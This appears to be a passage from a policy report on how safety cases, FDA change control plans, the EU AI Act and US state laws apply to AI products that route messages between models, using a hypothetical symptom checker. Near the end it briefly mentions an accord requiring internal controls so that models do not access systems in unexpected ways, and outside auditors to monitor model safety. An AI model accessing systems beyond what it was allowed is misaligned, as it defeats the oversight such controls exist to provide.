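The estimate also requires real messages, and the maker can collect those only by letting people use the product. Koopman warns against arguing that a period without accidents makes it safe to continue, because the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. He sees the same problem in releasing an update to a few users first. A small release can still limit how many people are harmed, but the maker needs good reason to think the product is safe before the first user opens it.

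Safety cases also take a lot of work. For a fleet of self-driving trucks, UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, expects the safety case to answer thousands of questions about things like mud on a sensor. The symptom checker's case is much smaller, but if three doctors each spend five minutes on each of the 610 test messages, the first line of evidence alone takes about 150 hours. The maker would have to repeat that work after every pool change, and some makers change their pools several times a year.

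The safety case shows which tests the maker can skip. After the March change, for example, the maker can keep its test results for model A. A maker that can't afford the remaining tests could change its models less often, or drop model B, which would also remove the claims about B, the router and the handovers.

### How regulators use safety cases for driverless vehicles

The autonomous vehicle rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to describe a safety case when they apply for a permit. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that it did not prescribe a standard because no single one covers automated driving as a whole. A company could therefore rely on SOTIF, UL 4600, both or neither, but it must state which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports the case. It doesn't have to submit all the evidence,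 which the DMV expects to be technical and voluminous.

The DMV also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers must keep refining the safety case for as long as the system is in use.

California changed its reporting rules in a way that fits Koopman's definition of an SPI. Companies used to report every time the automated mode switched off during testing, including when a driver took over as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only when a test driver took over because of a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. Similarly, a count of all fallbacks in a chat product would mix harmless ones with the few that left someone in danger.

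California requires testing as well as a safety case. A light vehicle must cover at least 100,000 test miles before commercial use without a driver, and a heavy one at least a million, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Manufacturers also need a permit modification for any of seven listed changes, including a new level of automation or new days of operation. Each modification brings further mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements, so Covington advises companies to plan time for them.

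The United Nations has taken a similar approach. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for controlling risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as also requiring manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

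Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks for companies such as Walmart, uses UL 4600 and calls it the "ideal foundation" for its safety case framework, partly because the standard does not require any particular design or technology. The quote comes from UL Standards & Engagement's own website and is Gatik's account of its method, not a regulator's approval.

SOTIF itself is under revision, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the new version as a working draft as of July 2026.

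*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies safety cases to AI systems in general, not just vehicles, and the symptom checker's safety case doesn't depend on anything specific to cars. But California can refuse a permit to a trucking company that won't describe its safety case, while the symptom checker's certifier can only withhold a certificate. The maker may not need that certificate unless the law treats its product as a medical device.

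## Medical device rules: approving changes in advance

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The symptom checker would probably qualify, so its maker would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. A general assistant might not qualify, even if people ask it about their liver tests, because the legal test is the maker's intended use, not the model inside.

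The FDA authorizes devices in three ways. It clears a device through a 510(k) submission if the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence.

The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With premarket approval, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires one. These rules suit a device that changes every few years, but Anthropic changed the models or classifiers behind Claude Fable at least four times between June and November 2026. If each change had needed a new submission, people asking about lab results would have waited longer for the August update that improved their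 answers.

The FDA's remedy is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In the original submission, the maker describes its planned changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without asking again.

### Legal basis

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers all devices, with or without AI. The FDA had proposed the idea in 2019 and was already accepting plans before the law changed. For example, its 2021 action plan on AI describes software that guides users through a heart ultrasound. The FDA authorised that software in February 2020, and its maker used a plan to cover future modifications.

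The FDA's detailed advice for AI devices is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, issued in August 2025, has the same three components. The advice is not binding, so a maker can use another approach that satisfies the law. Plans are also optional, as FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

A maker with an authorised plan must follow it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction.

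### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The description also states how often the maker expects to update the device.

For each change, the maker has to state whether a person or the software will make it. Software makes the change when a model keeps learning from use, as OpenAI's original GPT-5 router did. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far the device can change by itself.

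The maker also has to state whether a change applies to every device or only to some. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for certain patients at particular sites. Similarly, the symptom checker's maker might lower the threshold at a clinic with many elderly patients, so that more of their messages go to A. The plan would have to explain which local conditions justify the difference.

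The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects for each change:

- **Data:** where new training and test data will come from, whether they represent the people who use the device, and how the maker will keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and how the maker will avoid fitting the model too closely to its training data.
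- **Performance:** the study design, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- **Updates:** how the maker will release the change, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

A consultant at Innolitics described the arrangement as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved" (quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)). If a change fails its tests, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The maker can retest only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

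The maker should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the plan lets the failure rate rise by up to half a percentage point, to account for noise in the test. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, six updates could raise the rate by three points without failing a test.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The combined effect matters a great deal in a routed product. The symptom checker gives unsafe advice on 1.9% of urgent messages, within its 3% limit. Suppose the maker plans to raise the threshold so that B receives 20% of them instead of 10%, and to replace B with a cheaper model that fails on 14% instead of 10%:

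| Change | Unsafe advice on urgent messages |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold only | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% |
| Cheaper B only | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 14% = 2.3% |
| Both | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 14% = 3.6% |

Each change is within the limit alone, but together they exceed it.

### Labels and versions

Users should be able to learn that a device may change. The FDA recommends that the label state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After each change, the maker should update the label to describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. The label should not describe changes the maker has not yet made, because users could think the device already includes them. A public summary should list the planned changes and the tests they must pass.

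The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. A device has only one authorised plan at a time, and changing the plan usually takes a new submission. A maker also needs a new submission to add a plan to a device it already sells.

Another company that wants to use the symptom checker as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise a series of pre-approved changes could become the baseline for new devices without the FDA having reviewed the result. A changed version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

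### What a plan cannot cover

A plan has to keep the device within its intended use. It should normally keep the same indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA may allow narrow changes to these, such as naming an additional compatible device. Changes should aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and a device with 510(k) clearance must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

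The FDA uses hypothetical examples to show which changes need a new submission. In one, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies. After retraining, the maker finds that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

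In another example, a maker wants to give patients direct access to software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. This change also needs a new submission, even if the model is the same, because use by patients creates risks that the plan did not address. The symptom checker's maker would need a new submission to cover children or to suggest drug doses, no matter how well a new model answered such questions.

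### Applying the rules to routing

The FDA's guidance on these plans does not mention routers, so applying it to the three kinds of change is a matter of interpretation.

Selection is the easiest case. If the router follows a fixed rule and the models are fixed, the maker can argue that sending one message to A and the next to B is how the cleared device works. On that argument, the device hasn't been modified, so the maker needs neither a plan nor a new submission. The argument holds only if the maker described the router in the original FDA submission and tested every route, including what happens in an outage or when a user's allowance runs out.

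Changing the router is a modification, and the maker must assess whether it could significantly affect safety. Changing the threshold to double B's share of urgent messages raises the rate of unsafe advice on those messages from 1.9% to 2.8%, which seems significant. The maker would need a new submission unless its plan covered the change.

A plan meant to maintain or improve safety may still be able to include a cost-saving change. One of the FDA's examples allows a maker to speed up software that detects possible cancers, provided that its accuracy does not fall below a set level. By analogy, the symptom checker's plan could allow any threshold at which B receives at most 12% of urgent messages and still meets its own safety limit on them. The maker would have to retest B at each new threshold. The same limits could constrain a router that learns automatically.

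Replacing or adding a model fits these rules less well. The FDA's examples mostly involve retraining a maker's own model on new data, or using it with new equipment. A plan to "replace B with a better small model" may be too vague, because the replacement may not exist when the FDA reviews the plan. The maker can argue that strict tests limit the result, whatever the new model is like, but the FDA reviews how a maker will develop a change as well as how it will test it, and here the maker does not develop the model. The FDA has said that its list of suitable changes is not complete, so a maker should ask the agency before relying on such a plan.

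### A plan entry for replacing model B

The following entry is invented, and the FDA has not endorsed anything like it. A real one would be much longer.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Modification | Replace B with a newer small model from the same supplier. A, the router, its threshold and the product's instructions stay the same. Staff make the change for all users, at most twice a year. |
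| Data | New messages from several clinics, with correct advice set by doctors who have not seen either model's answers. The supplier agrees not to train on them. |
| Retraining | None by the maker, which records the exact version, its settings and what the supplier discloses about its training. |
| Performance | The tests in the next table, with the original B and the current B tested on the same messages for comparison. |
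| Updates | A new version number, release notes and an updated label. The old B stays available for 90 days in case the maker has to switch back. |
| Impact | The new B may give better advice. It may also handle casual wording worse, share more of A's mistakes, or mislead A when A takes over a conversation. |

The pass marks use the limits from the symptom checker's safety case, plus a limit on sending people to emergency care unnecessarily:

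| Route | Test messages | Pass mark | Limit supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages that the router sends to B | 400 | At most 36 unsafe answers | 12% |
| Urgent messages that B gets in an outage or after an allowance runs out | 400 | At most 36 unsafe answers | 12% |
| Urgent messages after a switch between A and B | 400 | At most 36 unsafe answers | 12% |
| Minor complaints that the router sends to B | 1,000 | At most 38 people sent to emergency care | 5% |
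| Urgent messages through the whole product | 1,500 | At most 33 unsafe answers | 3% |

A replacement is much more likely to pass these tests if it is clearly better than the old B. A model that gave unsafe advice on 10% of urgent messages, as the old B does, would pass each 400-message test only about 28% of the time. A model that gave unsafe advice on 6% would pass about 99% of the time.

The whole-product test is larger than the 610-message test in the safety case because the maker normally gets only one attempt. With the 6% model, the product as a whole would fail on about 1.5% of urgent messages, which is half the limit. It would still miss the pass mark about one time in five with 610 messages, and about one time in 70 with 1,500. The larger test takes more of doctors' time. If three doctors spend five minutes on each of the 2,700 answers to urgent messages, one replacement takes 675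 hours.

Testing after a switch needs particular care because the maker's logs contain conversations in which the old B wrote the early replies. To find out how well A works with the new B's replies, the tester must have the new B regenerate those turns, and the user's next message may not fit the new replies.

Hosted models cause two further problems. First, test messages are hard to keep secret, because each one goes to the supplier's computers and only a contract keeps it out of the next model's training data. Second, the supplier may retire the original B, after which the maker can't test it on new messages or switch back to it. The maker could save the original B's answers to a fixed set of messages, but a set that developers see repeatedly stops being a fair test. It would be better for an independent body to hold both the messages and the answers.

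### What the FDA has said about language models

In the January 2025 webinar, an FDA scientist confirmed that the guidance on plans applies to generative AI, including language models, but said it has no specific recommendations for them. Makers should discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, has met twice on the subject. It discussed how to oversee generative AI devices from development through use in November 2024, and digital mental health devices in November 2025, as MedTech Dive reports. The FDA told the committee in a briefing paper that there were still "open questions on the approach to regulating" such products.

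At least one device based on a language model is already on the market. The FDA cleared the product, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines what happens, under a clinician's supervision. The symptom checker also restricts its language model, allowing only three recommendations, but the restriction is looser because the model still picks among them.

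The agency's fullest statement so far is a discussion paper from August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it describes. It asks 26 questions, and by the October deadline patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

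Several ideas in the paper would affect routed products. Innolitics' detailed account quotes the FDA as wanting to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", and "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build products on. If the FDA adopted this position, neither a report on A alone nor separate reports on A and B would be enough for the symptom checker.

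The paper also proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain rates high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The FDA would also count sending everyone to hospital as a harm, which supports the emergency-care limit in the plan entry.

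After a change, a maker might repeat the tests that the device passed before release. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one way to arrange this. The FDA also asks which changes makers could handle through their own quality procedures, without involving the agency. The answer could determine whether a small adjustment to a router's threshold needs prior approval.

The most contested idea is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the device and its users change. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions and represents the view of companies that would save money. Koopman's objection that the public bears the risk applies here too. The trade may be worthwhile for a product that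 summarises diet advice, but it is a poor one for a product that could miss heart attacks, because such misses are rare, hard to detect in the logs and sometimes fatal before anyone notices a pattern.

### When the supplier changes the model

A plan assumes that the maker decides when its device changes. If the symptom checker uses a hosted model, the supplier may update the model on its own schedule. A medical device built on Microsoft's router with the default settings could have changed overnight, without a new version number or any action by its maker.

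The existing rules seem to leave the maker responsible. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission before it reaches patients, and the rules as the FDA describes them make no exception for a change that a supplier started. The maker could therefore be selling an unauthorised version without knowing it. The FDA asks about this problem in the discussion paper but has not yet given an answer.

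Innolitics advises makers to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also proposed that makers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced supplier changes. Such a test would catch large changes sooner than small ones. Suppose the symptom checker's maker sends B 200 new urgent messages each night and raises an alarm if more than 30 answers are unsafe. At B's usual failure rate of 10%, there would be a false alarm on about 1% of nights. If an update raised the rate to 15%, the chance of catching it would be about 45% on the first night and 95% within five nights. Doctors could not review 200 answers every night, so another AI model would have to judge most of them, and its mistakes would make the test less sensitive. Comparing B's answers with stored ones, as Gao and colleagues do, could reveal a new model sooner but would not show whether it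 was more dangerous.

Makers also know little about how a supplier built its model. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary "master file", which the supplier would submit to the agency in confidence. It would contain details such as the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions without seeing it. Submitting the file would not get the model approved for any use, so each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe.

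The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A large AI company may earn little from medical devices and have valuable secrets to protect. But it could commit to announcing updates without revealing any secrets, and that would help the symptom checker's maker more than a description of B's design would.

### Canada, the UK and the EU

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint principles for these plans in 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The principles are not binding and set no pass marks. "Focused and bounded" is probably the hardest principle for a routed product to satisfy, because a new language model can change every answer the product gives.

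Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Software is in the highest-risk class if it informs diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause death, as the symptom checker probably does. For that class, the maker needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Replacing B would almost certainly need approval, and so would February's higher threshold if it sent more urgent messages to B.

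The EU still allows some older devices to be sold under its previous rules during a transition period. A device loses this permission if its maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose, so the maker may have to choose between keeping an outdated model and seeking a full new certificate.

The 2017 regulation, as adopted, has no equivalent of the FDA's plans, but the EU AI Act allows for changes that a maker plans in advance.

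## What AI laws treat as the regulated thing

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is what people use, and it consists of one or more models together with the interface, instructions, filters and any router. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

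Rules for AI models and rules for AI systems cover much the same thing when a product runs on one model, but they differ when a product routes queries between models. Anthropic sold one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 also used a second model, Opus 4.8, to answer flagged questions. A law about models would require one assessment of the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared and a separate one of Opus 4.8, while a law about systems would require an assessment of Fable 5 as a whole, including its use of Opus 4.8. Only a law about systems directly covers the classifier that chose which model answered, because the classifier is too narrow to be a general-purpose model.

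### The duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires its provider, normally the company that developed it, to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

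Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

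The symptom checker's maker has none of these duties if it only buys access to A and B. A business that modifies a model can become its provider, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Routing messages between models doesn't modify them, so a product with ten models could have ten sets of model documentation and nothing about how the models work together.

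### The duties on high-risk systems

Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or if a product safety law listed in Annex I covers it and requires an outside assessment. The symptom checker is probably high-risk as a medical device, which comes under Annex I.

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks (Article 9), govern its data (10), document it (11), make it keep logs (12), explain it to the organisations that use it (13), allow for human oversight (14), and make it accurate, robust and secure (15). It must also put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it (43). These duties apply to the whole system, including the router and the rule for what happens when a user's allowance runs out.

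The dates have changed. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026:

| What the rules cover | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

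The symptom checker might belong in both of the last two rows, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. The amended Article 43(3) requires the maker of such a product to follow the medical device procedure. It does not specify which date applies, so a cautious maker would plan for the earlier one.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to products already on sale only after a significant change in design, which the Act's recitals equate with a substantial modification. If the symptom checker is on sale before August 2028, its maker could replace B that July without triggering the rules, but the same replacement in September might bring the whole product under them. This gives makers a reason to rush changes through before the deadline and then leave the product unchanged, even if a better model comes out.

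The 2026 amendments also affect whether a router counts as a "safety component". The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of things like efficiency and performance, but Article 6(1b) makes an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health. A router that can send a question about chest pain to the weaker model probably falls within that exception, even if the maker installed it to save money.

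### Substantial modification and planned changes

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Commission's page for Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

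*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the idea to EU product law. Under the Commission's guide to that law, the Blue Guide, the question is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The maker does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

Article 43(4) also contains the Act's nearest equivalent to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. When a system keeps learning after release, changes to it are not substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance, the first assessment covered them, and the technical documentation describes them.

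It is less clear whether staff can use such a plan to make changes by hand. On a narrow reading they can't, because the exemption mentions only systems that continue to learn, and would be unnecessary if every planned change were already exempt. On a broad reading they can, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes all planned changes, with or without learning. Schnurr leans towards the broad reading. He gives the example of a routine update to a hospital's risk-scoring system under a plan declared in advance, which he considers unlikely to count as a substantial modification. The broad reading also makes more sense for safety, because the narrow one would let a router retrain itself unattended but require a new assessment when engineers retrain it and check the result.

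### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify situations in which the system could become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring after release. The maker (Article 19) and any organisation that uses the system (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

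The Act does not list "which model answered" among the required records. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. But a maker whose logs omit the model would struggle to meet Article 12, because it could not tell whether a run of bad advice began when B changed. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a medical product, since an injured user may not complain until later.

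### When a business becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), another business becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on the system
- makes a substantial modification to it
- gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk

Suppose a clinic buys the symptom checker and raises the threshold so that B gets more messages. If the maker's assessment covered the threshold's full range, the clinic has made a planned change and remains a user. If the clinic manages to set the threshold outside that range and B's extra mistakes make the product fail the accuracy requirement, the clinic becomes the provider of its modified version.

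The original maker then stops being the provider of that version but has to help the new provider. In 2026, the European Union specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A maker can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general assistant will presumably put that statement in its terms, so a business that builds a symptom checker on the assistant would get less help.

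### Case one: adding a model from another supplier

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, and the symptom checker's maker buys access to model C from a new supplier. C costs less than A and gives unsafe advice on 4% of urgent messages. The router now sends 60% of urgent messages to A, 30% to C and 10% to B, so the product gives unsafe advice on

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

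of them, up from 1.9%.

C's supplier must provide the information that Article 53 requires about a general-purpose model. Article 25(4) also requires the supplier and the maker to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies that Article 25(4) covers and made breaches punishable by fines. The requirement also covers openly downloadable general-purpose models, although it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

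The maker remains responsible for the product. It must update its risk management and documentation, test the new routes and decide whether the change is a substantial modification. If so, the product needs a new conformity assessment. The maker can reuse old results for anything that model C does not affect, but that may not be much, since even model A now receives a different selection of messages. Medical device law would probably also require the notified body's approval.

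Whether the rise to 2.8% affects compliance may depend on what the maker promised. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker declares in the instructions for use. A maker that declared "at most 3%" in January still meets its own figure, while one that declared 1.9% does not. Schnurr notes that makers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition requires more testing at the start but leaves more room for later changes.

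It is harder to say whether a maker can "foresee or plan" a model that did not exist at the first assessment. A plan that names C and its tests should qualify. A plan to "add suitable models" probably should not, because the assessor would have had nothing to assess. A plan falls between these two if it names no model but fixes the tests, the pass marks and the share of urgent messages a new model may receive. Schnurr lists a vendor swapping the underlying model among the changes that the Commission's guidelines need to address.

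The supplier may also update C without telling anyone. Schnurr points out that the Act contains little on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of changes. Article 25(1) covers any third party that makes a substantial modification, so read literally, it could even make the supplier the provider of the symptom checker. A court would probably resist that result, because the supplier may not know that the symptom checker exists. The maker can prohibit unannounced updates in the written agreement.

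For a general assistant, using an outside model could also change who enforces the law. Under the amended Article 75(1), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. If OpenAI added another company's model to ChatGPT, only some routes would meet this condition, and the article has no rule for such a mix. ChatGPT might still stay with the AI Office on a separate ground that covers very large online platforms and search engines. The problem doesn't arise for the symptom checker because medical devices remain under national authorities.

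### Case two: retraining the router

If the maker keeps A and B but retrains the router on the past year's messages, no supplier has to do anything, because neither model has changed. The maker has to work out whether the new router affects compliance and whether the first assessment covered the change.

If the router learns continuously, the maker can use the exemption in Article 43(4), as long as it documented the limits in advance, for example that B may never receive more than 12% of urgent messages. If the router starts sending B more than 12%, the exemption no longer applies. If engineers retrain the router by hand, the maker has to rely on the broad reading of the definition.

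The maker can't argue that the change is too small to matter just because the models are the same. Schnurr describes a company that adjusts the scoring weights and cut-off in a recruitment tool, and notes that this can shift the risk even though no code or training data has changed. In his hospital example, an update to a risk-scoring system improves its accuracy for elderly patients. But an alarm system on the ward uses those scores to set its thresholds, and nobody has tested it with the new scores. The alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. B is in the same position when a retrained router begins to send it harder messages.

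The symptom checker is the easier case because one maker is responsible for both the router and the product containing the two models. Suppose instead that a clinic bought two separately assessed symptom checkers and built its own router to choose between them. Each maker could truthfully report that its product had not changed, but nobody would have assessed the combination. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, which would support treating the clinic's combination as a high-risk system. Schnurr still finds it unclear where the modification would lie in such a case and who would be responsible for it.

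Makers often try a new router on a small share of live users first. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests under supervision, with a registered plan and participants' informed consent. The 2026 amendments extended it to medical devices. But Article 60 applies to systems not yet on the market, and Schnurr is uncertain whether a trial inside a product already on sale counts as research on the new version or as its release. If it is a release, sending 1% of users through an unplanned router could require a new assessment.

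A series of small retrainings could also add up to a large change without any one of them being substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of the cumulative effect.

### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they meet their duties on models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and requires a "Model Report" for each one.

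The chapter is explicitly about models, not systems, but it also asks companies to consider the software a model will run in, because this can change how well the safeguards work. The report must describe the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ. Under the code, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore be two versions of one model, and Fable 5's classifiers and fallback would count as safeguards that Anthropic must describe and justify. The company must update the report if a change materially weakens its case that the risk is acceptable.

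A router that only saves money gets much less attention. It is relevant under the code if it changes a systemic risk, for example by sending requests for help with weapons to a model with weaker safeguards. How it routes questions about chest pain is outside the safety chapter, and the code does not require a company to publish how often each model answers.

One part of the code applies to the company itself. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign specific people to oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks. These people could be held responsible for a badly tuned safety classifier even if nobody has changed the model.

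### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Deploying a model means making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments.

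A router is not a frontier model, so retraining one does not by itself require a new report under SB 53. A fallback model needs its own report only if it passes the threshold and is new or substantially modified. Redirecting biology questions from one existing model to another, as Anthropic did in August 2026, would not require a report on the new combination. The law does cover safety classifiers indirectly, because large developers must describe in their frameworks how they reduce catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

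SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the symptom checker missed fifty heart attacks on fifty different days, they would not count as a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act also defines its scope by model. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above a similar computing threshold and some smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers, a technique called distillation. The distillation rule would have been useful for routed products, because the cheap model in a pool is often a distilled version of the expensive one. The governor signed the act that December on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A router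 could contribute to a reportable incident, but neither state requires developers to test the router separately.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the newest commitments come from an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding.

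According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for internal controls, partly to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

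Little else is known about what the auditors will examine. "Model safety" could mean the safety of each model alone or of the products built from the models. An auditor who took the phrase literally could examine GPT-6 Astra thoroughly and never test what happens when a ChatGPT user reaches a limit. A broader reading is possible because the concern about unexpected access seems to be about agents and their tools, which are parts of a system.

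The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. The White House statement, as Reuters reports it, does not say whether the auditors will publish their findings or how independent they must be of the companies that pay them.

### Models or systems?

The best argument for regulating models is that very few companies can train the most capable ones, while any business can build a product on them. A regulator can closely examine a few developers, but not every company that connects two models to a router. Dangerous capability also comes from the model. If a model can help someone make a weapon, every product that contains it needs safeguards, and a thief who steals the weights gets the capability without those safeguards. An assessment of a product's strongest model also remains useful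 when the company retrains its router.

Laws that get stricter as training gets larger place the fewest requirements on small models, even though a small model can be the riskier part of a product. The symptom checker's B is the more likely of its two models to miss an emergency, but it probably falls below the computing thresholds in both Europe and California.

The argument for regulating systems is that harm to people comes from what a product does, which depends on much more than the model. Claude Fable 5 handled long conversations about self-harm far better with its app's instructions than without them. A bad router can make the symptom checker much more dangerous without any change to A or B. Testing the models alone would miss both effects.

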